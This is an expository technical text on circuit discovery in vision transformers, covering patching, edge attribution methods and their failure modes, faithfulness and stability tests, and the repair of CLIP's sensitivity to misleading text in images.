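The simplest patching experiment replaces a single activation. Joseph and Nanda gave an early demonstration of the toolkit in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. They patched one attention head at the class token, which changed a ViT's prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". They did not establish whether the head plays the same role in other pictures.

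*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also uses patching, in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. It compares an image of two objects, A and B, with an image that gives a count of one. Copying the middle-layer activation at object A from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. That position shows only one object, so the activation must have included some information about the number of objects in the whole image.

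Both experiments insert an activation to see whether it can produce an answer. ACDC and Vi-CD instead start with a working network and corrupt one connection at a time to see whether the answer stays the same. As with inserting and deleting patches of stripes, the two approaches can give different results when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, because corrupting one leaves the other intact.

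### Choosing a behaviour and a metric

Vi-CD usually looks for a class circuit, which is a set of edges that lets the model recognise one class, such as zebras. For each class, Żukowska and colleagues used 128 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly, so the circuit explains the model's successes on that class but not its mistakes.

The search also needs a number that shows how much each edge matters. ACDC normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after patching:

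$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

Suppose a model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.90, "horse" 0.06 and "dog" 0.04. Patching an edge swaps the probabilities of "horse" and "dog". The KL divergence is about 0.008, so a threshold below that would keep the edge even though the probability of "zebra" hasn't changed.

Vi-CD uses the target logit difference instead, because it relates more directly to the classification decision. Żukowska and colleagues compare this difference with a threshold for each edge, so it appears to mean the change in the chosen class's logit when the edge is patched. (In research on language models, the term usually means the logit of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong answer.)

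A metric that follows only one logit can miss a change in the prediction. If patching an edge leaves the zebra logit at 8 but raises the horse logit from 5 to 9, the prediction changes from zebra to horse while the zebra logit stays the same. The best metric depends on the task. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did worse with the logit difference on one language task and better with the task's own metric on another.

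### Making a pair of images

Each clean input needs a corrupted counterpart without the information under study. In text, changing one word is often enough. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which changes the correct verb from "are" to "is" and almost nothing else.

Images are harder to corrupt than text because a zebra covers many patches, and there is no standard "no zebra" patch to replace them with. Vi-CD takes its inpainted images from ForAug, a dataset of ImageNet photographs whose makers outlined each object and then filled that area with plausible background.

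Simpler kinds of corruption would change what the search finds:

- **Noise** removes the zebra but adds a texture unlike anything in the training data. The search could then keep edges that respond to the noise.
- **Blurring** removes the stripes but may leave a zebra's colours and outline. Edges that carry this coarse information would have similar activations in both runs, so the search could miss them.
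- **A plain grey fill** inside the object's outline leaves a zebra-shaped silhouette.

Inpainting is therefore a sensible choice, though any traces it leaves could have the same effect as noise.

The image pair also determines what the circuit can contain. Żukowska and colleagues point out that edges carrying only background information have the same activations in both images, so patching them changes nothing. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the circuit on the object. But a class circuit for a water bird would leave out the water even if the model relied on it. Finding that part of the computation would require a pair with the same bird and different backgrounds.

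Other corruptions can isolate more specific information. *V-SEAM* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, edits an object, one of its attributes or a relation between objects before patching. Żukowska and colleagues study circuits that respond to misleading text, so they treat the photograph with added text as the clean input and the original photograph as the corrupted one.

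### Drawing the graph

The number of edges in a ViT-B depends on how finely one divides the inputs. Each of the 12 layers adds 13 senders (12 heads and one MLP). The attention block in layer $l$ can therefore receive from $1 + 13(l-1)$ senders, counting the image input as one. The MLP in that layer can also receive from the layer's own heads, for a total of $13l$ senders, and the output can receive from 157.

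| Inputs in each attention block | Edges in the whole network |
|---|---|
| Separate query, key and value inputs for each head | 32,491 |
| One input for each head | 11,611 |
| One input shared by all heads | 2,041 |

The largest count matches the figure Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 Small, which has the same arrangement of layers and heads. Vi-CD uses the smallest graph, which merges the inputs of all the heads in a layer into one "attention-input" node but still treats each head as a separate source.

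Merging makes the search much shorter without changing the network's computation, but it loses detail. The graph can show that an MLP's output matters to the attention block in layer 9, but not which head uses it, or whether it affects that head's attention pattern or the values the head copies. Each edge also carries the sender's output at every token, so the circuit doesn't show where in the image the information was.

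### Testing the edges

Let $r_u(x)$ be what component $u$ writes to the residual stream on the clean image $x$, and $r_u(\tilde x)$ what it writes on the corrupted image $\tilde x$. For a candidate circuit $C$, the input to component $v$ is

$$\mathrm{in}_v^C = \sum_{u\in\mathcal P(v)} \big[i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal P(v)$ contains every component that can send to $v$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

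In a tiny example network, heads A and C both feed an MLP called B, and all three write to the zebra logit. Each outputs a single number. B subtracts 2 from its input and returns the result, or zero if the result is negative. A responds to stripes and C to grass.

| Run | A | C | Input to B | B | Zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Corrupted image | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
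| Clean image with edge A → B corrupted | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

To test the edge from A to B, we send B the corrupted value of A and keep A's connection to the output unchanged. B now receives 1 + 1 = 2 and returns 0. The logit falls from 6 to 4, so with a threshold of 0.5 the edge stays in the circuit. Patching either edge from C changes nothing because C has the same value in both runs. The final circuit is A → B, A → output and B → output, and it gives the original logit of 6.

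C is missing from this circuit even though it adds 1 to the zebra logit and helps B pass its threshold. A linear decomposition would count that 1 as C's contribution. Circuit membership depends on the difference between the two images, not on the size of a component's contribution.

The example also shows why the network has to recompute B. If B → output always carried the value of 2 stored from the original clean run, corrupting A → B would not affect the logit, and the search would discard every edge that doesn't lead directly to the output. Hanna and colleagues state explicitly that the clean term in the equation, $r_u(x)$, must be the component's output on the current run, after any earlier patches have changed its input, although the notation could suggest a stored value.

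ACDC begins at the output and works backwards. At each component it tries to remove the incoming edges one at a time, and makes the removal permanent if the metric changes by less than the threshold. Vi-CD follows this sequence with its own metric. (An appendix states the rule the other way round, with the low-scoring edges kept, which is presumably a slip.)

Testing edges in sequence helps when the network has backup routes. If either of two edges is enough to recognise the zebra, removing one barely changes the logit. Removing the other as well then causes a large drop, so the search keeps it. A method that tested each edge in an otherwise intact network would discard both. However, the order of testing can determine which of the two edges the sequential search keeps.

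Żukowska and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each class, aiming for a sparse circuit that retained over 80% of the model's performance. The thresholds ranged from 0.016 to 0.072 for ViT-B and from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP. They aren't comparable between the models because the two kinds of score have different scales.

### Measuring what the circuit can do

The threshold limits the loss from each removal, but hundreds of small losses could add up, so the finished circuit needs its own test of faithfulness. Żukowska and colleagues use accuracy for this test because their definition requires a different measure from the one that guided the pruning.

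With every edge in the circuit, the network behaves as it does on the clean image. With none, it behaves as it does on the corrupted image. Hanna and colleagues use these two cases to put different tasks on the same scale:

$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. If a model scores 5 on clean inputs and 1 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 4.4 has a normalised faithfulness of 0.85. Vi-CD reports plain accuracy instead, with random sets of edges for comparison.

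### Estimating every edge from gradients

Exact patching needs a new run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a very small change there:

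$$\mathrm{EAP}(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, $L$ is a loss such as the negative of the class logit, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the receiver's input on the clean image. All of these values can be computed with one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

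EAP can't use the KL divergence as its loss. Before any patching, the divergence between the model's output and itself is zero, its lowest value, so every gradient is zero.

On three language tasks, EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. But in a small model, Syed and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between EAP's scores and the true effects of patching, which EAP overestimated by about a factor of two. They recommend using EAP to discard the least important edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

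Hanna and colleagues improved the estimate by measuring the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs instead of only at the clean one. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gives each edge the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings, and $m$ is the number of steps (usually five). In a ViT, this amounts to blending the two images pixel by pixel, because the step that turns patches into tokens is linear apart from a constant. The zebra gradually fades into the inpainted background.

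On six language tasks, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. Circuits based on exact patching scores were sometimes better than both. They also found that a circuit can share many components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful.

### Where a first-order estimate fails

A gradient describes a curve only near the point where it was measured. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a problem when attention saturates, meaning that a head gives almost all its weight to one token. A small change in the attention score then hardly affects the weight, although a large change would.

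Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and its attention scores on the clean image are 8 for the first token and 0 for the second. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.9997. On the corrupted image, both scores are 0 and the weight is 0.5. The true change is therefore about −0.50, but the gradient of the weight with respect to the first score is only 0.000335 on the clean image. EAP multiplies this gradient by the change in the score, −8, and estimates a change of −0.003. It would treat an edge that halves the head's attention to the first token as almost irrelevant.

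| Calculation | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.50 |
| EAP | −0.003 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | −0.30 |
| EAP plus one second-order correction | −0.013 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.48 |

(For EAP-IG, this assumes that the attention score changes in a straight line as one image fades into the other.)

Kramár and colleagues found many such missed effects in the queries and keys of a language model with 12 billion parameters. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the corrupted query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after it. In the example, this gives the correct change of −0.50.

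Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is +0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to +0.01. Self-repair can cause this near-cancellation. To address it, they repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

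The two rows with second-order corrections in the table follow a method from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. If $g$ is the gradient, $\delta$ the change in the activation, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, they estimate the effect as

$$g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

The second term measures how quickly the gradient changes. Dividing its size by the size of the first term gives a reliability score, and a value near or above 1 indicates that the EAP estimate is unreliable. In the saturated head, the score is about 4, which correctly indicates a problem, but a single correction is still far too small. Splitting the change into several steps works much better.

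Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error in language models comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the non-linear function at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Fixing one softmax therefore won't fix every estimate. They suggest using gradients to screen all components and correcting only those with poor reliability scores.

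### The benchmark on two vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random pruning on a ViT-B trained on labelled ImageNet images and on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They used the same merged graph for every method and measured how accurately each circuit recognised its class as the number of edges fell.

| Method | Result on ViT-B |
|---|---|
| Vi-CD | Near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of edges |
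| EAP-IG | Needs about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for similar accuracy |
| EAP | Close to random pruning at every circuit size |

In a graph with 2,041 edges, 10% is about 200 edges. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD again found small, accurate circuits, while the other methods had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the edges. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps for EAP-IG made little difference.

The percentages apply only to this graph. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, rather than 10%, but their graph was larger, so their target was 325 to 650 edges.

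This is strong evidence that Vi-CD finds smaller circuits than the two gradient methods on these models. It doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from exact patching, because Vi-CD also tests each edge after removing others. EAP and EAP-IG score each edge with the rest of the network intact, so they can miss backup routes even if their estimates are accurate. Hanna and colleagues separated these two factors in their language experiments by including circuits based on exact patching of each edge on its own, but the vision benchmark has no such comparison.

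Saturated attention may also help explain why EAP did so badly on ViT-B. Inpainting a large object changes many tokens at once, so the corrupted activations may be far from the point where EAP measures the gradient. Nobody seems to have checked how often this happens in a vision transformer, though the reliability score would be one way to do so.

### Circuits for related classes

If a network recognises similar objects in similar ways, the circuits for those objects should share edges. Żukowska and colleagues measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 120 have a similarity of 120 / 280 = 0.43. Two random sets of 200 edges from the merged graph would share about 20, giving a similarity of about 0.05.

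In OpenCLIP, the circuits for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis overlapped much more with each other than with those for revolvers or tench, a fish. The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles, and had little in common with the animal circuits. Repeated searches for the same class don't return identical circuits, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared only the edges that appeared in every search for a class.

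They also searched for circuits that distinguish one class from another, using equal numbers of images from both. Most of the edges in these circuits also appeared in the separate circuits for both classes. The model seems to tell two classes apart with largely the same connections it uses to recognise each one. However, the researchers pooled each class's edges over many searches, which made matches more likely.

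Shared backgrounds are unlikely to explain the overlap between dog breeds, since the corrupted images keep the background. But a shared edge doesn't have to carry the same information for both classes. It could carry evidence of pointed ears for one breed and short legs for another, and both circuits would still include that edge.

Circuits with features as nodes can show more of the information that passes through the network. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) builds them for individual images using cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to several later layers. It ranks features and connections by attribution and removes the least important, rather than patching every edge. On CLIP, these circuits averaged 24.4% higher faithfulness than circuits built from sparse autoencoders, and they also scored higher on DINO and a supervised ViT. Żukowska and colleagues suggest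 combining the two levels of detail by first finding the important edges and then identifying the neurons that carry interpretable information along them.

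## Checking a circuit

A circuit can pass its faithfulness test and still be a poor explanation. It might give the same answer for too many images, depend on information from outside the circuit, or be one of many circuits that would pass. Researchers can detect most of these faults by rerunning the network under different conditions. Much of the evidence comes from language models, where researchers have been extracting circuits for longer.

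### A circuit that answers "zebra" too often

Żukowska and colleagues measure the accuracy of each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a zebra circuit that answered "zebra" for every image would score 100%.

The patching setup rules out the most extreme version of this fault. If the circuit's edges carried corrupted activations as well, the network would simply be processing the inpainted image, and would give its usual answer. The circuit therefore has to respond to something in the area that the inpainting removed, but that could be any large animal. Suppose we test two circuits on 100 photographs of zebras and 100 of horses (the numbers are invented):

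| Circuit responds to | Zebras called "zebra" | Horses called "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 95 | 3 |
| Any large animal | 98 | 96 |

A test on zebras alone would favour the second circuit.

Pruning may even encourage this. Some edges lower the zebra score, for example by carrying evidence for "horse". If the search removes every edge whose removal barely lowers the score, it will remove these too, because removing them doesn't lower the score at all.

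One warning sign is a circuit that does better than the whole model, because it can't explain the mistakes that only the model makes. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) extracted class circuits from ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected to fool classifiers. The full network got 7% right and the circuits got 94%. They attribute this to the circuits leaving out neurons that respond to spurious cues. That may be partly true, but they also tested each circuit only on its own class, and removing the neurons that support other classes would raise the score too.

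The same sign appears in language models. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a normalised faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the full model. A score that high suggests that the circuit omits components that normally suppress the answer. Vi-CD's results can't show this sign because its class circuits use only images that the full model classifies correctly, so no circuit can exceed the model's score of 100%.

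Żukowska and colleagues partly answer this objection. They took CLIP circuits for ten ImageNet classes, merged the circuits for each pair of classes, and tested each merged circuit on images of both. The merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training, which they could not have done if they had favoured one class on every image.

However, the ten classes include a church, a parachute, a golf ball and a fish, which are much easier to distinguish than a zebra and a horse. The test is also weak evidence about each circuit on its own, because the edges that rule out "church" may all come from the parachute circuit. A better check is to run the zebra circuit alone on horses, donkeys and other similar animals, with each animal inpainted in the corrupted copy, and report how often the answer is "zebra".

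### Keeping the behaviour and losing it

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is corrupted. In the notation of Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, $E$ is the set of all edges, $C$ is the circuit, and the two tests measure

$$\text{sufficiency} = \mathrm{Acc}(C), \qquad \text{necessity} = \mathrm{Acc}(E \setminus C),$$

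where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy when only the edges in brackets carry clean activations. A good circuit has a high first value and a low second one.

Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Suppose a network recognises a zebra if information gets through either edge A or edge B. A circuit containing only A is sufficient but not necessary, because B still works when A is removed. If the network instead needs both edges, a circuit containing only A is necessary but not sufficient. Self-repair can also make a circuit look unnecessary.

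Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four ways to run these tests:

| Input to the network | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
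| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

The top two rows test sufficiency and the bottom two test necessity. The two sufficiency tests can disagree. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring whole components in a corrupted run also lets clean information travel along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

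Vi-CD's benchmark uses the test in the top row, so its accuracy figures measure sufficiency. *Beyond Patching*, a study of language models, uses a "recovery score" that, despite its name, tests necessity. It corrupts the highest-ranked components and tracks how quickly performance falls.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence of words. Corrupting the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. Each circuit also kept more of the behaviour than any of 100 random edge sets of the same size.

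A removal test needs its own random controls, because removing any few hundred edges might make the model answer wrongly. The informative result is the difference in effect between removing the circuit and removing a random set of equally many edges.

### What the corrupted activations still supply

Vi-CD's circuits leave out edges that carry only background information, because inpainting doesn't change the background. But those edges stay active during the accuracy test and still supply that information.

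Suppose, with invented values, that "zebra" needs a score of 4 to beat every other class for a photograph. The animal adds 3 and the savannah behind it adds 2. The circuit contains only the edges that respond to the animal. In a Vi-CD test, those edges supply 3 and the rest of the network still supplies 2 from the inpainted savannah, so the total is 5 and the answer is "zebra". If we instead replace the edges outside the circuit with their averages over many photographs, they might supply only 0.5, which lowers the total to 3.5 and changes the answer.

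So when Vi-CD gets near-perfect accuracy from fewer than 10% of the edges, those edges are enough to carry the difference between the two images, but not necessarily enough to recognise a zebra by themselves. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing activations with averages, or with activations from a similar input, removes only what varies between the inputs. They consider this useful because it isolates one narrow task from everything else the model is doing. Claims about the circuit should therefore be limited to that task.

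High accuracy on the corrupted images alone is a simple sign of this problem. If the model still classifies 40% of the inpainted photographs as zebras, a circuit with 80% accuracy has restored only two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The remedy is to test the finished circuit with a second kind of corruption, such as averages or an inpainted image with a different background.

*Beyond Patching* tries to avoid choosing a corruption. It computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights for several wordings of each prompt, then averages over the wordings, which should cancel whatever depends on them. Within each layer, it then finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these averaged gradients, separately for attention and MLPs. An attention head or MLP matrix ranks highly if it has a large share of those directions and the gradients in its part of the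 layer agree across prompts.

On twelve tasks in two small language models, the rankings were about as good as or better than those from EAP and its variants. In one well-studied task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. But the method ranks components, not edges, and its recovery score still uses corrupted inputs. An image version would also need a substitute for rewording. Different photographs of zebras might work, but if most of them showed savannah, the shared gradient would include the savannah too.

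### Scores that change with the test

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace whole components, edges or complete paths
- what to replace them with
- which tokens to include
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. They also retested a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original researchers had described this circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole components. Its faithfulness turned out to be very sensitive to such details, and the results were similar for other known circuits. Miller and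 colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing a circuit in language models. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit. A source-level test keeps every edge that leaves a component if the circuit includes any of them. Source-level testing raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with edge-level testing.

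This can happen in the merged graph that Vi-CD uses for a ViT-B, which has 2,041 edges from 157 sources. A circuit could contain one edge from each source, or under 8% of the total. A source-level test would then restore all 2,041 edges, and the circuit would appear to perform as well as the whole model, whichever edges it contained.

Vi-CD avoids this problem by restricting the network to the selected edges. But its merged graph makes the accuracy test more permissive than it sounds. An edge into an attention block feeds the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads, so keeping it is equivalent to keeping 36 edges in the most detailed graph. A circuit with 10% of the merged edges may need a much smaller share of the detailed ones, but the accuracy test can't show whether it does.

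The choice of replacement activations can change a study's conclusion as well as a circuit's score. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether Pythia models use different circuits for rare and common words. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt as replacements, edges found only for one frequency range helped slightly more on that range than on others, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. When they used average activations, the difference was not significant in any model. Replacing activations with zeros also removed most of the difference, but it damaged the larger models so badly that they had little performance left to compare.

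Vision studies differ in the same ways. Anani and colleagues test their image circuits by setting everything outside the circuit to zero, while Żukowska and colleagues replace it with activations from inpainted images. Accuracy figures from the two studies therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model and class.

### Different circuits for the same class

Żukowska and colleagues tested whether Vi-CD finds the same circuit when the images change. They ran it 20 times for each of ten classes, with a different sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with a similarity of 0.7 would share about 165 edges.

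Pooled over the classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class. Edges that leave attention heads were the least stable in both ViT-B and CLIP, and most of them appeared in fewer than 90% of the runs. The overlap rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as a sign of redundancy in the model. If several overlapping sets of edges can recognise a zebra, different runs may find different sets, and each is a valid circuit. They suggest that a search produces a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one.

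The other interpretation is that the data and the search rule don't determine the circuit well enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.050, an edge's true effect is 0.051, and the estimate varies by about 0.005 between samples. The edge will appear in just over half of the runs even if the model has no backup for it. The search is sequential, so each such decision also changes the later ones. Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge that small differences can build up in this way.

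The effect of sample size shows that sampling noise plays a part, but it doesn't rule out redundancy. When two routes are equally good, noise determines which one the search keeps, and a larger sample makes the result more consistent. A more direct test would find the edges unique to each of two circuits for the same class. If corrupting either set alone does little damage but corrupting both does a lot, the two sets are backups for each other. If corrupting both still does little damage, they are marginal edges that happened to fall on different sides of the threshold.

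### Circuits that look different but work the same way

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this question most thoroughly, again in language models. They defined four ranges of word frequency and a mixed control condition, then ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models. Depending on the model, the average similarity between runs was 0.385 to 0.795 within a condition and only slightly lower, 0.366 to 0.763, between conditions.

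This gap was small but statistically reliable, so comparing edges alone would have suggested that the models process rare and common words differently. The researchers then added the edges unique to one condition to the edges shared by all five, and measured how much accuracy improved on each frequency range. The improvement on other ranges was 81% to 97% as large as on the range where they had found the edges. Only 1–2% of the edges unique to one condition appeared in all three runs. As in Vi-CD, the unstable edges mostly involved attention.

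The tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the transformers used different components for each rule. The tests found differences in both the edges and their function.

Given these results, a similarity of 0.5 between the circuits for two corgi breeds means little until we know the similarity between repeated runs for one breed. Even if circuits differ more between breeds than between runs, that doesn't show that the model recognises the breeds in different ways. Running the Pembroke circuit on photographs of Cardigans, and the Cardigan circuit on photographs of Pembrokes, would give much better evidence.

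The study also shows which edges to report when runs find different ones. Keeping only the edges shared by every condition recovered 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, and it did worst in the largest model. Keeping the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. For repeated runs of one condition, a majority vote raised accuracy by about 5 points. Keeping only the edges found in every run is therefore a bad way to get a "core" circuit, because it can discard both of two interchangeable routes.

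### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Anani and colleagues build the repetition into the search. Their method works with any procedure that turns a set of images into a circuit:

1. Start with 50 images of a class and delete each one with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Find a circuit using the images that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Include a component if there is strong statistical evidence that its inclusion rate is above 95%, and reject it if the rate is below 5%. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

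The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If someone swaps one of the 50 images, the swap can affect only the runs in which that image survives, which is 40% of them. A component's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 0.4, from above 0.95 to above 0.55, and a majority of runs would still include it. In general, with deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the majority decision survives up to

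$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or swapped images. Here that is $\lfloor 1.17 \rfloor = 1$. The statistical confidence is 99.9%.

The proof by Anani and colleagues rules out a component changing from certified inclusion to certified rejection. This is slightly weaker than their claim that the circuit is guaranteed to stay unchanged. A component whose rate fell to 0.60 would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold, so a new search would abstain and leave it out.

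On ResNet-101, certified circuits had an accuracy of 95% on ImageNet and kept 34% of the neurons, compared with 83% and 70% for the best ordinary circuits. They also beat a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improved the results more than averaging alone. In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. The image results are weaker evidence because, as described earlier, each circuit was tested only on its own class. The ImageNet test also reused the images from the search.

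The benefit for vision transformers was much smaller. On a ViT-B/16, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points. These circuits consisted of MLP output channels, so they included no attention heads and weren't selected edge by edge. The experiment therefore didn't cover edges from attention heads, which most need a guarantee because they are the least stable part of Vi-CD's circuits.

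Repeating the certification with 40 random seeds on ResNet-101 gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds changed only the random deletions from one fixed set of images, while each Vi-CD run used a new sample, so this overlap isn't comparable with Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8.

Certification could also take a lot of computation for Vi-CD. For ResNet-101 it took only 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the researchers scored each image once and reused the scores. Vi-CD can't reuse scores this way because it searches sequentially, and each result depends on which edges it has already removed. Anani and colleagues estimate that a threshold of 0.9 would need about 150 runs even if they all agreed, and for Vi-CD each run would be a complete search.

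A stable circuit can still contain a spurious cue. For the class "digital watch", certification dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which presumably appeared in only some of the photographs. But a neuron that responded to grass would probably survive certification if almost every zebra in the sample stood on grass.

### An order for checking a circuit

A reviewer can do the cheapest checks first and stop when one of them undermines the claim. Only step 6 requires new searches.

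1. **Establish what the researchers tested.** Find out how they divided the network, what replaced the missing activations, and whether they kept single edges or everything leaving a component. If it was a source-level test, ask for an edge-level one.
2. **Look at the baselines.** Compare the circuit with the full model, with the model on corrupted images alone, and with random circuits of the same size. A circuit that beats the full model needs an explanation.
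3. **Use new images, including other classes.** Test a zebra circuit on zebras that played no part in the search, then on horses. If it calls the horses zebras, it is at best an animal circuit.
4. **Remove the circuit.** Compare the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size. If the behaviour survives, the circuit may be one of several routes, and the researchers shouldn't call it the mechanism.
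5. **Change the corruption.** If accuracy collapses when averages replace the inpainted activations, the circuit depends on information from outside it, or the averages have disrupted the network. Testing random circuits with the same averages helps to separate these explanations.
6. **Repeat the search on separate samples.** Report how often each edge appears, and test a majority-vote circuit as well as the individual ones.
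7. **Compare circuits by what they do.** Before claiming that two classes use different mechanisms, run each circuit on the other class's images and compare the difference in edges with the difference between repeated runs.

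## Misleading text in images: head-level and circuit-level repairs compared

CLIP can read words in an image as well as recognise objects, and the two abilities sometimes conflict. It may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose because someone has written "Goose" on it. Researchers call such images typographic attacks, and have tried to repair the fault by editing attention heads and by editing circuits. Misleading text makes a cleaner test than background cues because one can add text to a photograph and leave the rest almost unchanged.

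### Finding the heads that pass on text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first trained linear classifiers on the class token after each layer of five OpenCLIP models to find the layers where written words reach it. The classifiers' accuracy at predicting the object rose gradually through the network, while their accuracy at predicting the written word stayed low in the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half, and passed 99% at the end. Attention blocks raised both accuracies and MLPs tended to lower them, so the researchers searched only among attention heads.

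Their method, also called Dyslexify, selects heads in two stages. The first is a readout. The researchers added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of the class token's attention to patches went to the text:

$$T_{l,h} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}} \alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}.$$

The denominator leaves out the class token's attention to itself. If a head gives 90% of its weight to the class token, 8% to the text and 2% to other patches, it scores 0.8 on that image, even though it attends little to any patch. The score also doesn't measure what the head outputs, which is the usual weakness of attention maps.

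The second stage is an intervention that removes heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures accuracy on images with and without added text. It skips a head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on images with text. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. The method therefore uses the readout to order the tests and the measured accuracy to choose which heads to remove. The search may never reach a head that transmits information about the text but has a low attention score.

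Dyslexify zeroes a head's contribution to the class token but leaves its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. Later layers then process the changed class token, so the edit has a wider effect than Gandelsman and colleagues' mean-ablations, which change only the final sum, but a narrower one than removing the head completely.

### What the repair gains and costs

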